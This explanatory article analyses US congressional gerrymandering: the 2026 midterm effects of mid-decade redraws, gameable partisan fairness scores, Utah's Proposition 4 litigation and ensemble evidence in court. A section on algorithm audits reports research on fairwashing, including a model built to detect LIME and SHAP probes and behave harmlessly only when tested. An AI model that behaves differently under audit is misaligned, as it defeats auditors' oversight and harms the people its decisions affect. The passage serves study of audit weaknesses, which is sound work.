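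Both strategies have worked. Wisconsin's Republicans tested their 2011 draft maps against bad election years and kept a large majority for twelve years. Brookings' *How the Texas gerrymandering battle could impact the midterms* reports that Republicans won 234 U.S. House seats in 2012 with fewer votes than Democrats, and that their outsized majorities lasted until 2018. Democrats took more risks after the 2020 census. Political Wire's *Redistricting Didn't Hurt House Democrats Overall* (2023) quotes the Cook Political Report's finding that Republicans had mostly locked in safe seats, while Democrats drew as many Democratic-leaning seats as they could. In 2022 Democrats won 24 of the 25 seats they had drawn for themselves in Illinois, Nevada, New Mexico and Oregon.

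### What the new districts looked like beforehand

The districts Republicans drew in 2025 and 2026 seemed like reasonable risks at the time. Trump would have received more than 54 percent of the 2024 vote in all but one of the districts they hoped to gain, according to the Associated Press's *Trump-backed Republican redistricting sought a midterm edge. It didn't work* (2026). Before the election, Decision Desk HQ's *Don't be a dummy about 2026 gerrymandering* pointed out that many of the new seats leaned Republican by about 10 points or more. The party opposing the president had won only about one in ten such seats in midterms from 2006 to 2022. But an average over several elections can hide one bad year in which many of these seats flip at once.

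Election reports usually give margins instead of vote shares. A district that Trump won 55 percent to 45 percent is "Trump +10," and a 5-point swing in vote share moves the margin by 10 points.

The national map also looked difficult for Democrats. Kamala Harris lost the 2024 popular vote by 1.5 points, and she would have had to win it by about 3.4 points to carry a majority of the new districts, according to Axios' *How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win* (2026). In May, Morris estimated that Democrats would need to win the House vote itself by about 4 points (*Democrats now have to win the House vote by 4 points*, 2026).

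By September, Democrats were running about 10 points ahead of their 2024 presidential margins in special elections. Axios' *The math behind a Democratic wave — or a GOP upset* (2026) calculated that a national swing that large would give them 230 seats to the Republicans' 205. The same month, Brookings' *Democrats on track to outperform 2026 House forecasts* (2026) predicted a Democratic gain of 25 to 30 seats, "short of a landslide."

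### The November results

Democrats won at least 257 seats, their most since 2008, according to *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?* (Rakich, 2026), an analysis for the news site Votebeat. The table compares the results in six states with the aims of their new maps. The North Carolina and California results are based on the November 9 count in *Did Re-Redistricting Actually Hurt Republicans?* (Trende, 2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank.

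| State | Aim of the new map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Five more Republican seats | Republicans gained one target and lost two seats they already held |
| North Carolina | Eleven Republicans and three Democrats | Four Republicans and ten Democrats |
| Florida | Four more Republican seats | Republicans gained none of the four |
| Alabama | One more Republican seat | The Democratic incumbent won |
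| Tennessee | One more Republican seat, for all nine | Republicans gained the Memphis seat but apparently lost another |
| California | Five more Democratic seats | Democrats apparently gained five |

In Texas, Republicans won only one of their targets, the 32nd district. Nichols (2026) reported in *The fatal assumption behind Republicans' redistricting strategy* that they had redrawn the 34th to raise Trump's 2024 margin there from 4 points to 10, but the Democrat Vicente Gonzalez held it by nearly 16. Republicans also lost the 23rd district, which Trump had won by 15 points, and the 15th, which he had won by 18. They lost the 15th by 25 points on the early count.

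The Florida races were much closer. Democrats won three of the targeted districts by 3.8 to 5.3 points, according to Cameron's figures. In Alabama, Shomari Figures kept the redrawn seat with nearly 54 percent of the vote, according to News From The States' *Trump's gerrymandering push flops as Democrats win redrawn seats* (2026).

Tennessee came closest to a textbook dummymander, a gerrymander that backfires on the party that drew it. To break up Memphis, Republicans redrew the 4th district in a way that cut Trump's margin there from 44 points to 24. The Democrat Victoria Broderick appeared to have won the district by 280 votes.

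Elsewhere, many of the lost seats were in districts the mapmakers had barely changed. Nichols found that Republicans lost most heavily in such districts in Ohio and North Carolina. Republicans had concentrated on two Democratic seats in Ohio and one in North Carolina, and had not reinforced the seats they already held.

### Whether the maps backfired

On November 4, Nichols reported that Republicans were on track for a net loss of as many as eight seats in the seven states where they had redrawn the maps, after hoping to gain 15. Hammann and Birenbaum (2026) gave an early verdict that the Texas map had backfired, in *Texas Republicans' gerrymander backfires as Democrats gain ground in U.S. House delegation*. But a loss of seats doesn't show that a map backfired, because Republicans might have lost as many seats or more under the old lines.

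Trende tested this state by state. For each district, he compared the Republican margin in the 2026 House race with Trump's margin there in 2024, then used the median change as the state's swing. He subtracted that swing from Trump's margin in each district of an older map and counted the seats each party would have won.

In North Carolina the median swing was about 17.4 points in the margin, or 8.7 points of vote share. In the ten-district example, a swing that large would flip every seat the two gerrymanders were drawn to win. It gave Democrats ten of North Carolina's 14 seats under both the new map and the older one, so by this measure Republicans lost no seats by redrawing. But Trende's older map appears to be the one court-appointed experts drew for 2022, not the one the legislature had passed for 2024, so his result doesn't settle whether Republicans should have kept their own map.

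Two other analyses were less favorable to the North Carolina redraw. Rakich compared the results with the 2024 maps and called the state "maybe a dummymander." The New York Times' Upshot, quoted in Political Wire's *Redistricting Wars Didn't Really Backfire on Republicans* (2026), concluded that the Republican effort there had backfired, "if only barely."

In all three analyses, the Republican redraws did not backfire overall. Rakich estimates that Republicans won several more seats than they would have under the 2024 maps, with gains in Texas and Florida. The Upshot found that outside North Carolina the new maps either helped Republicans or made no difference.

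Trende's estimates suggest where the gains came from. In Texas, Republicans would probably have lost the 15th and 23rd districts under either map, since the redraw hardly changed how those districts leaned, but they would not have won the 32nd under the old map. In Florida, the new lines strengthened two Republican districts that the party might otherwise have lost. In Tennessee, the redraw made no net difference, because without it Republicans would have kept the 4th district but not gained Memphis.

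California's new map, adopted in response to Texas, may have gained Democrats very little in a year this good for them. Their five gains there look like losses that the Republican plan provoked, but Trende estimates that the old map would have left Republicans with five seats, or perhaps four. The new map also packed Republican voters into the district of a Republican incumbent, Jay Obernolte, who had a slim lead and would probably have lost under the old lines.

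Utah is the reverse case, because a map that replaced a Republican gerrymander may have saved Republican seats. The court-ordered map put Salt Lake City's Democrats into one district, which guaranteed the party a seat but left the other three districts heavily Republican. The old map split the city's Democrats among districts, and Trende's swing suggests that three Republicans could have lost under it.

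All these estimates depend on guesses about how people would have voted in districts that no longer existed, with different candidates. Trende acknowledges that incumbents might have faced other challengers, that the *Callais* ruling may have raised Black turnout, and that officials were still counting votes when he wrote. Using a single swing for each state is also crude, since margins in the three Texas districts above moved by about 23 to 43 points.

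Trende's method could also understate the damage from a redraw. About three in five voting-age residents of the new 15th district in Texas were new to its Republican incumbent, Monica De La Cruz. If she lost votes because these residents didn't know her, the redraw made the measured swing larger, and applying that swing to the old map would subtract votes she might have kept there. The effect is hard to estimate. In Florida, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz won a redrawn district where about two-thirds of voting-age residents were new to him.

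### What neutral maps would have given

The Upshot also estimated the result if every state had used maps drawn by party-blind methods. Democrats might then have come close to a two-thirds majority in the House, or 290 seats, compared with the 257 they won. They might have gained nearly 20 seats in Texas, Florida and Georgia alone.

In the ten-district example, neutral lines protect a party against a landslide better than either gerrymander does. The Upshot's estimate suggests the opposite for Republicans in 2026, probably because real gerrymanders don't give every winning district the same margin. Republicans drew some seats close to 55 percent and kept others far above it, so even a huge swing was enough to flip only some of them. Gerrymandering had also left fewer close districts that could change hands, as Kenny and colleagues found.

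This estimate covers all partisan maps, including those from earlier in the decade, so it can't show whether the 2025 and 2026 redraws were wise. It is also less certain than a comparison with last year's lines, because it assumes that the candidates and votes of an unusual year would carry over to very different districts. But it seriously weakens the case for treating the Democratic landslide as proof that gerrymandering no longer works. By the Upshot's figures, Republicans may have gained more seats from gerrymandering in 2026 than in earlier elections, even though they lost the House.

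### Reliance on the 2024 vote

Jonathan Rodden, who had studied the effect of geography in Florida with Jowei Chen, saw the main weakness in the new maps before the election. He writes in *Did Mid-Decade Redistricting Make Congressional Districts Less Competitive?* that Republicans who supported the redraws argued that fresh data would show where voters had realigned, so the party could add seats without extra risk. Their mapmakers seemed to aim for districts that were at least 55 percent Republican in the 2024 presidential vote.

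Rodden counted the competitive districts in six states, treating a district as competitive if the parties were within 10 points of each other. There were five based on the 2024 vote, and 15 based on the more usual method of averaging several elections, in this case all statewide races from 2016 to 2024.

The choice of data reversed the apparent effect of redrawing the districts. Measured by the 2024 vote, the number of competitive districts fell from two to none in Texas and from five to one in Florida. Measured by the longer average, it rose from two to four in each state.

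The danger is clearest in South Texas. Latino voters there moved sharply toward Trump in 2024, and Republicans drew three districts in the Rio Grande Valley on the assumption that the shift would last. Nationally, about four in ten Hispanic voters supported Trump in 2024, but only about a third said they voted for a Republican House candidate in 2026, according to the Associated Press. Democrats won all three districts. Levitt, the law professor, told the Associated Press that some of the people drawing the maps had been overconfident.

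Averaging over more past elections would have revealed the risk in South Texas, but it would not have predicted much of the result elsewhere. Rodden counted no competitive districts in Tennessee by either measure, and Republicans apparently lost one there anyway. He counted four in North Carolina, where Republicans lost six seats they already held and failed to take their one target. Averaging helps a mapmaker see which places may return to earlier voting patterns, but it can't predict the size of a national swing.

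### Whether a better forecast would have saved them

Republicans could have foreseen part of the swing, because the president's party usually loses House seats in a midterm. They could hardly have known its size. Texas adopted its map 14 months before the election, and even forecasts made in September 2026 were too low. Florida's mapmakers, who finished in May, had more warning.

A mapmaker with a perfect forecast could have done much better. In the ten-district example, the party could draw seven districts at 59 percent and three at about 36 percent, which still averages 52. It would keep all seven after a swing as large as North Carolina's. In an ordinary year, it would win one seat fewer than on the cautious map and two fewer than on the aggressive one. The same optimizer could find such a map if its user were willing to give up those seats.

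Rodden writes that Republican incumbents and strategists who feared thinner margins helped stop redraws in Indiana, Nebraska, Kansas and South Carolina. Wolf (2026), in *Trump's redistricting wars are not over yet*, writes that their caution probably saved seats in Indiana. Elsewhere, mapmakers were improving maps that already favored their party and had to leave incumbents' districts mostly intact. Rodden thinks that if they had drawn the maps from scratch, they could probably have both gained seats and reduced the number of competitive districts.

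Republicans would not have kept the House even with better maps in the seven redrawn states. The hoped-for gain of 15 seats and the early estimate of an eight-seat loss differ by 23. If Republicans had won those 23 seats, Democrats would still have had more than 230, well over the 218 needed for a majority.

Trende argues that one election is also too short a test, because Republicans will use these maps again and could do well with them in 2028 or 2030. The maps still favor Republicans after the landslide. Wolf calculates that Trump would have carried 234 of the districts used in 2026, up from 230 under the 2024 maps, and that the median district is about 3 points more Republican than the country. But Republicans lost the power to pass new maps next year in seven states, including Texas and North Carolina. Wolf doesn't expect Democrats to try a redraw in either of those two states, so the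 maps that disappointed Republicans there in 2026 will probably still be in use in 2028.

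## Whether a map or an algorithm can be tuned to pass its audit

A mapmaker who knows how reviewers will judge a map can run their test on every draft. Paul Mitchell, the demographer who drew California's 2025 map, told Wang that software helps him mainly by giving feedback on drafts (*AI Is Already In the Redistricting Fight*, 2026). It might show, for example, that a draft has fewer Democratic districts than he could get, or splits 60 cities when the program's own maps usually split 34.

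In an audit, someone other than the maker tests a map or algorithm against a stated standard. If the maker can keep adjusting the map or algorithm until it passes, the audit is useful only to the extent that the maker has to give up some advantage to pass. For district maps, researchers can measure that loss in seats.

### Three scores that disagree

A partisan score is a single number meant to measure how much a map favors one party. Three such scores have figured in lawsuits or state law. In each formula, a positive result is supposed to mean the map favors party A.

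- Efficiency gap = (B's wasted votes − A's wasted votes) / all votes cast
- Mean-median difference = A's median district vote share − A's mean district vote share
- Partisan bias = A's share of seats if it had exactly half the vote − 1/2

A wasted vote is one cast for a losing candidate, or one beyond the half that a winner needs. To calculate partisan bias, an analyst assumes a uniform swing, shifting the vote in every district by the same number of points until the parties are tied statewide.

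Suppose party A has 53 percent of the vote in each of five districts and so wins every seat. Its mean and median vote shares are both 53 percent, so the mean-median difference is zero. In every 100 votes, A wastes 3 and B wastes 47, so the efficiency gap is 44 points. Partisan bias has no clear value, because lowering A's share to 50 percent in each district leaves all five tied.

The mean-median difference and partisan bias are both scores based on partisan symmetry, or equal seats for equal votes. *Implementing partisan symmetry* (DeFord, Dhamankar and colleagues, 2020) proved that under a uniform swing, a map is perfectly symmetric exactly when its district vote shares are symmetric around their average. Shares of 37, 47, 57 and 67 percent meet this condition, but they no longer do if the last is changed to 60. The calculation does not account for where voters live or which maps are possible.

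This causes problems in a state that strongly favors one party. The table compares two maps of an imaginary state with a 70 percent Republican vote and four districts with equal turnout.

| | Map with a Democratic district | Map without one |
|---|---|---|
| Republican vote share in each district | 43, 78, 79 and 80% | 60, 64, 77 and 79% |
| Seats | 3 Republican, 1 Democratic | 4 Republican |
| Mean-median difference | 8.5 points toward Republicans | 0.5 points toward Republicans |
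| Partisan bias | 25 points toward Republicans | 0 |
| Efficiency gap | 15 points toward Democrats | 10 points toward Republicans |

The two symmetry scores classify the map that gives Democrats a seat as a Republican gerrymander and the map that gives them none as fair or nearly fair. The efficiency gap indicates that the first map favors Democrats.

DeFord and colleagues showed that real Utah maps behave the same way. With four districts, the mean-median difference equals the average vote share minus the midpoint of the lowest and highest shares. Republicans won 71.55 percent in Utah's 2016 U.S. Senate race. If Democrats carry one district, the lowest Republican share is at most 50 percent, so the highest would have to be at least 93.1 percent for the difference to be zero. Even a district made from the most Republican precincts anywhere in the state would reach only 88.8 percent. Every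 map with a Democratic seat therefore scores as a Republican gerrymander, a result DeFord and colleagues call the Utah paradox.

Supporters of symmetry scores reply that the scores are meant for competitive states. In 2007, two supporters, Bernard Grofman and Gary King, suggested using them only where each party has 40 to 60 percent of the vote. In recent Senate elections, about half the states fell outside that range, and the scores can also mislead within it. Republicans won 58 percent of the vote in Texas's 2012 Senate race. When DeFord and colleagues applied those votes to simulated maps, most of the maps with unusually many Democratic seats scored as Republican gerrymanders on the mean-median difference.

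### Searching for a gerrymander that passes

Ratliff, Somersille and Veomett (2024), in *Don't Trust a Single Gerrymandering Metric*, used an optimizer to look for gerrymanders with acceptable scores. They used short bursts, which repeatedly restart from the best map found so far, and allowed only maps whose score stayed within a fixed range. For the efficiency gap, the range was 8 points either way, a figure from the paper that introduced that metric. They applied the same range to the mean-median difference. They ran the search for both parties in three legislative bodies in each of six states. The table gives some of the largest seat totals they found.

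| Legislative body | Party | No limit on scores | Mean-median difference within 8 points | Efficiency gap within 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, U.S. House (36 seats) | Republican | 34 | 34 | 30 |
| Texas, U.S. House | Democratic | 16 | 16 | 13 |
| Pennsylvania, U.S. House (18 seats) | Republican | 15 | 15 | 11 |
| Pennsylvania, state House (203 seats) | Republican | 145 | 145 | 123 |
| Pennsylvania, state House | Democratic | 98 | 98 | 98 |

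Limiting the mean-median difference made a party lose a seat in only one of the 18 bodies. A tighter limit wouldn't help much, because maps with extreme seat totals have the same range of scores as ordinary ones. DeFord and Veomett (2024), in *Bounds and Bugs*, found the same for the mean-median difference and partisan bias on every map they tested.

The efficiency gap did better, reducing Republicans' seats in Texas from 34 to 30. Ratliff and colleagues still call it gameable, since it didn't reduce Democrats' seats in either chamber of Pennsylvania's legislature. There they found single maps that gave Democrats the most seats of any in the search while keeping all four scores they studied within range, so requiring a map to pass several scores isn't a reliable defense either. A stricter limit would rule out more gerrymanders but also ordinary maps. In Oklahoma and Massachusetts, none of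 5,000 congressional maps drawn without partisan data had an efficiency gap within 8 points of zero.

A limit on seats is harder to get around. More than 98 percent of DeFord and colleagues' simulated Texas maps gave Republicans 22 to 27 seats, based on the 2012 Senate vote. A court that accepted only totals in that range would hold an optimizer to 27. The comparison with 34 is rough, because Ratliff and colleagues used the 2014 Senate race, in which Republicans did better. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that a seat limit based on an ensemble removes much more of the advantage. Ratliff and colleagues also conclude that, within an ensemble, no score they studied detects gerrymanders better than a count of seats.

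### Utah's legislature chooses its own tests

Utah Republicans wrote two symmetry scores into law in 2025, five years after DeFord and colleagues described the paradox. The fullest account of what followed is *Ruling and Order* (2025) by Dianna Gibson, the trial judge in the case.

The dispute began with Proposition 4, a ballot measure that Utah voters approved in 2018. It created an independent redistricting commission, banned maps that "purposefully or unduly" favor a party, and ranked neutral rules, with equal population and keeping cities and counties whole near the top. It also told mapmakers to use the best available data and statistical methods, "including measures of partisan symmetry." DeFord and colleagues found no record of political scientists objecting to that phrase before the vote.

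The legislature repealed Proposition 4 in 2020. The next year it adopted a congressional map that divided Salt Lake County, which has the state's one large concentration of Democrats, among all four districts. Voting-rights groups and residents sued. In 2024 the state supreme court held that legislators need a compelling reason to weaken a government reform that voters have passed. On August 25, 2025, Gibson reinstated Proposition 4, barred further use of the 2021 map and gave the legislature until October 6 to replace it.

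Legislators passed two laws that day. One, S.B. 1012, adopted a new map, called Map C. The other, S.B. 1011, set the tests for judging it:

- Partisan bias had to be exactly zero.
- The mean-median difference could be no more than 2 percentage points.
- Experts had to compare the map with at least 4,000 simulated ones. It failed if the partisan makeup of its districts was further from typical than in 95 percent of them. In some circumstances, experts first had to discard the simulated maps that failed the bias test.

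The law also raised the standard of proof for partisan purpose. Legislators applied the bias test only to congressional maps, and their own districts would have failed it.

Sean Trende, the analyst who later estimated how the 2026 redraws had affected each state, drew Map C for the legislature. He started from the 2021 map and joined the four pieces of Salt Lake County into two, with each precinct's past votes visible on his screen. He gave legislators at least ten maps, including some from simulations, each with a sheet showing its result on the bias test, and all of them passed. The redistricting committee's two chairs then chose five to publish, leaving out one that Trende had drawn with a district in the northern part of the county.

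Trende testified that the partisan data would have been worthless to him because it covered 2012 to 2020. Gibson answered that precincts' past votes were still informative and that Proposition 4 banned using such data, whatever its age. One of the committee's chairs had himself criticized a map submitted in 2021 because its author had used the same program.

### What the experts disputed

The experts largely agreed that the bias test was a poor fit for Utah. Christopher Warshaw, a political scientist who testified for the plaintiffs, explained that a map could pass only if Democrats would win two of the four districts in a tied election. To draw such a map, a mapmaker has to split Salt Lake County's Democrats between two districts, and Democrats then lose both in a normal Utah election. Gary King, who helped invent the test, had written that it suits only places where control could change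 hands. Jonathan Katz, a leading authority on it, testified for the legislature without examining the new law. In a 2023 paper he had acknowledged that Republican lawmakers in Utah would prefer this measure. Michael Barber, another expert for the legislature, recommended using several measures and comparing each with a neutral ensemble.

Proposition 4 did call for measures of symmetry, as the legislature argued. The legislature also argued that lawmakers could choose those measures, but Proposition 4 banned partisan favoritism and ranked its neutral rules, and the simulations showed that the bias test worked against both the ban and the ranking.

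Three experts presented ensembles, and Trende had also used one that the ALARM Project made in 2021. The table shows what share of the maps in each ensemble had a Democratic-leaning district, before and after removing the maps that failed the bias test. The percentages for the ALARM Project and Trende follow from the counts in the ruling.

| Ensemble | Maps | With a Democratic district | With one, among maps that passed the bias test |
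|---|---|---|---|
| Jowei Chen, for the plaintiffs | 10,000 | 99.9% | 5 of 11 maps |
| ALARM Project | 6,000 | 45% | 4% |
| Trende's main set, for the legislature | 100,000 | 60% | 16% |
| Barber, for the legislature | 50,000 | About half | 6.5% |

In every ensemble, the bias test removed most of the maps that had a Democratic district. In Trende's ensemble, the maps that kept counties whole and had compact districts were the most likely to fail.

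The ensembles disagreed much more about what a normal Utah map looks like. Map C has no Democratic-leaning district, which makes it an outlier among Chen's maps but unremarkable among the others. Gibson preferred Chen's maps because Chen had programmed Proposition 4's rules in their order of priority. The ALARM Project had followed the law that replaced Proposition 4. Trende had told his program to ignore the boundaries of five counties, including Salt Lake, and nearly half the maps in his main set had districts in disconnected pieces. Barber reported that his program minimized county splits, but he had left Salt Lake County off the program's list of counties, and 98 percent of his maps divided it among three or four districts when two would have been enough. More than 41,000 of his 50,000 maps were exact copies of at least one other.

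Chen exposed many of these problems by analyzing the other experts' maps. His own code wasn't public, but he gave it to them, and they identified no errors in it. Trende objected that Chen's maps were more compact than anything real people would draw, and Barber complained that the same northern Salt Lake County district kept appearing in them. Chen replied that this district follows from the rules, since two cities straddle the county's southern border and keeping them whole tends to group the south of the county with the neighboring county.

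Audit results depend heavily on the choice of baseline. In an earlier study by DeFord and colleagues, only 5.7 percent of 100,000 Utah maps had a Democratic seat. They used a single race with a weak Democratic candidate and had no rule about counties, while Chen combined 17 contests and followed Proposition 4. A party free to choose the election data and the rules could have made a Republican sweep look typical. Proposition 4's ranking of the rules, which voters approved in 2018, removed much of that freedom, but not all of it. McWhorter and DeFord point out that redistricting laws don't cover spanning trees, which influence what many samplers treat as typical.

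The best evidence against Map C came from Trende's own simulated maps. When Chen kept only the simulated maps with four or fewer county divisions, Map C fell outside the range that Trende had used to approve it.

### The ruling and the next election

On November 10, 2025, Gibson blocked both laws. Map C had passed the bias test, and its mean-median difference was 1.45 points. But its least Republican district was 56.1 percent Republican, higher than the least Republican district in 99.97 percent of Chen's maps. Gibson also cited an efficiency gap of 11.7 points toward Republicans. This is weaker evidence because, with only four districts, a single seat moves that score by 25 points.

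Gibson adopted the plaintiffs' Map 1, one of Chen's simulated maps that an expert had changed slightly without using partisan data. A side that picks its map from an ensemble can cherry-pick, but here the choice could hardly have changed the number of Democratic seats, since all but seven of the 10,000 maps had one Democratic district.

Rob Axson, the state Republican chairman, called the decision "the arrogance of a judge playing King from the bench," according to Deseret News' *Judge throws out Utah Legislature's congressional map* (2025). In February 2026, the state supreme court refused a Republican request to restore the old lines, according to Bloomberg Government's *Utah Supreme Court Rejects GOP Bid to Halt New Congressional Map* (2026). Three days later, a federal panel denied a separate Republican request, as Bloomberg Government's *Utah Federal Court Denies Republican Suit to Block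 New House Map* (2026) reported. A petition drive to repeal Proposition 4 also failed. The lawsuit continues. As of December 4, 2026, the state supreme court had not ruled on a new law that lets a three-judge panel take over some constitutional cases, according to KSL's *Utah Supreme Court justice who signed Proposition 4 repeal petition will stay*.

Gibson had written that a tied statewide election "simply does not occur in Utah," but a year later one nearly did. Alberty (2026) reported in *Utah's congressional vote totals swung farther left than any other state* that Utah's congressional vote moved further toward Democrats than any other state's. Schott (2026), in *How the blue wave would have hit Utah's old congressional map*, applied the new votes to the 2021 districts and found Democrats ahead in two of the four, with the margins in all four within 3 points. The next day Schott (2026),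 in *Utah Republicans' least favorite judge may have saved them a House seat*, calculated that the legislature's alternative to the court's map would also have given Democrats two seats, one more than they won under the court's map.

In a near tie, then, the legislature's map, Map C, would have split the seats evenly, as the bias test predicted. But Democrats would have lost all four districts in every earlier contest that S.B. 1011 required experts to use, and a test based only on a tie does not count those results.

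Republicans also lost their two-thirds majorities in the state legislature, for the first time since 1998. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Ignoring voters on redistricting led to GOP’s big Utah Legislature loss* (2026) reports that Governor Spencer Cox, a Republican, acknowledged the enormous role of national politics but also faulted lawmakers for ignoring voters on several issues, starting with redistricting.

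### Fairness measures for other algorithms

A similar dispute began in 2016 over COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. *Machine Bias*, by Julia Angwin and colleagues at the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, reported that among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups, and both claims were largely correct.

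The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained why in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*. For any group,

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, PPV is the share of people flagged as high risk who reoffend, and FNR is the share of reoffenders the program misses. If two groups have different values of p, a program with the same PPV and FNR for both must have different false positive rates, unless its flags are never wrong or it catches no reoffenders.

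Suppose 50 people in one group of 100 reoffend, and 20 in another group of 100 do. A program flags 60 percent of the reoffenders in each group, and 60 percent of the people it flags in each group reoffend. In the first group, it flags 30 reoffenders and 20 others, so it wrongly flags 40 percent of the 50 people who don't reoffend. In the second, it flags 12 reoffenders and 8 others, so it wrongly flags only 10 percent of the 80 who don't reoffend.

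Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Unless prediction is perfect or the two groups reoffend at equal rates, a score can't meet three conditions at once: people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in both groups, reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and so do non-reoffenders. Whoever chooses an audit's measure can therefore often determine its result.

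The COMPAS dispute was harder to settle than Utah's because nobody had ranked the errors a risk score can make. Utah's voters had already ranked the rules for drawing a map, so experts could simulate the maps those rules produce. But no simulation can show whether it is worse to jail someone needlessly or to release someone who reoffends.

### Making an unfair system look fair

A company can also deceive an auditor about what its system does, which researchers call fairwashing. In *Fairwashing* (2019), Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues demonstrated a program that searches for a short list of rules that closely imitates an unfair model but scores better on a fairness measure. A company could present the rules as an explanation of its decisions and keep using the original model. Kazuto Fukuchi and colleagues showed in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2020) that a company could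 instead publish a selection of real decisions that looks both fair and representative.

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that used race to decide real cases but applied a harmless rule when two popular explanation tools, LIME and SHAP, tested it. These tools feed a model many altered inputs and track how its outputs change. Because the altered inputs often look unlike real cases, the model could detect them.

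A district map can't work differently in an audit than in an election, because the same public lines apply in both. The closest parallel in Utah was in the comparison maps, where Barber's description of his program left out how it treated Salt Lake County.

Wider access defeats some of these tricks. Auditors who draw their own sample don't have to trust the company's selection, and those who can check live decisions can see whether the decisions follow the published rules. Stephen Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors should also see a model's internal workings, its training data and its developer's documents. An auditor with the code could easily find the switch in Slack and colleagues' model because it was a separate component. A similar switch spread through a large neural network would be much harder to find. Even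 full access wouldn't settle which fairness measure to use.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer that relies heavily on an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, but the law sets no minimum for this ratio. If a tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

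In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers for compliance and found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify, and outsiders can't check. Employers with poor results also have a reason to keep them private, because rejected applicants could use them in discrimination suits. The published audits may therefore be the more flattering ones.

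The state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department. At the end of 2025, enforcement still depended mainly on complaints from applicants, who may not know an employer used such a tool.

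| | Utah's congressional map | New York City's hiring tools |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the test | Voters set the standard; a judge rejected the legislature's substitute | The city sets the calculation; employers decide whether it applies to them and hire the auditor |
| Who sees the data | Experts for both sides, who also examined each other's maps | The auditor; the public sees a summary |
| Neutral baseline | Simulated maps that follow ranked rules | None; the audit compares groups with one another |
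| Cost of failing | The map | Nothing for a poor ratio; fines of up to $1,500 per violation for ignoring the law |

### Audits that are hard to tune for

Utah's most useful protection was that voters set the standard before anyone drew the map, and the legislature couldn't lawfully replace it with one the map already met. Giving an opposing expert access was nearly as important, because Chen had every reason to look for the missing county. New York could copy part of this by assigning auditors itself, inspecting employers at random and letting the auditor choose which applicants' records to examine.

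Testing a map with votes the mapmaker didn't use also helps, since a map that looks ordinary in one past election may not in another. In Ohio, Herschlag and colleagues used some elections held after the state had adopted the last of its maps. It is hard to tune a map to pass an audit like that. But such an audit also gives the auditor more discretion, and officials who want to know in advance whether a map is legal can fairly object to it.

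If the law sets a fixed cutoff, a mapmaker can tune a map to pass even against a good ensemble, by generating the same ensemble and choosing the most favorable map that still passes. With the 2018 votes for governor, a Republican mapmaker in Ohio could take two more seats than the most common result and stay within the ensemble's typical range. Drawing the final map at random from the ensemble would prevent this, as long as nobody edits the result afterward, as North Carolina's legislators did in 2019. But a random draw would leave out local knowledge. Tyler Simko, who works on the ALARM Project, told Wang that only people can contribute some of it, such as a community's wish not to be split along a particular river.

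## What courts did with ensemble evidence of partisan gerrymandering

In five major cases decided between 2018 and 2023, challengers asked judges to throw out partisan gerrymanders, using simulated maps as evidence. The judges mostly believed the challengers' experts, but Pennsylvania was the only state where a court-ordered replacement map lasted for more than one election.

### Pennsylvania, 2018

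In June 2017 the League of Women Voters and 18 Democratic voters, one from each congressional district, challenged the map that Pennsylvania Republicans had passed in 2011. Democrats had won five of the 18 seats in each of the three elections under it, with 44 to 51 percent of the vote. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court took over the case in November and told a trial judge to report by the end of the year (*League of Women Voters of PA v. Pennsylvania*, 2018). The judge refused to let the challengers obtain legislators' documents about their motives, so the challengers relied heavily on what experts could infer from the map.

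Jowei Chen generated 500 maps that followed the state's traditional rules and compared them with the enacted map. He measured compactness by dividing each district's area by the area of the smallest circle that could contain it.

| Measure | Enacted map | 500 simulated maps |
|---|---|---|
| Districts with more Republican votes in six statewide races, 2008–2010 | 13 | At most 10 |
| Counties split | 28 | 11 to 16 |
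| Municipalities split | 68 | 40 to 58 |
| Average compactness | 0.28 | About 0.38 to 0.46 |
| Mean-median difference toward Republicans | 5.9 points | At most 4 points |

The legislature's neutral rules could not explain the result, because the enacted map followed them less closely than any of the simulated maps did. Chen then drew a second set of 500 maps that protected 17 incumbents, whatever their party, and none had 13 Republican districts. Across both sets, 259 maps kept a district with at least as large a share of Black adults as the one in the enacted map, and none of those had 13 Republican districts either. Chen found that geography gave Republicans a small advantage, but not nearly enough to produce a split of 13 seats to five.

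Wesley Pegden presented the √(2ε) test, which he had helped devise. The enacted map was more biased, as measured by the mean-median difference, than 99.999999 percent of the maps the test reached. Wendy Tam Cho, an expert for the legislators, reviewed both analyses. In *LWV v PA Expert Report*, Cho drew attention to Pegden's statement that the map was a gross outlier among all possible maps of Pennsylvania, though his test doesn't need to examine all of them.

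The trial judge found Chen and Pegden credible. He noted that their simulations left out some legitimate aims, such as keeping communities with shared interests together, and that courts allow legislators some partisan intent. According to the Federalist Society's *League of Women Voters v. Commonwealth of Pennsylvania* (2018), he recommended upholding the map because he thought the challengers had offered no standard a court could apply. The justices disagreed with him about the law and ruled 5–2, along party lines, that the map violated the state constitution's requirement that elections "shall be free and equal."

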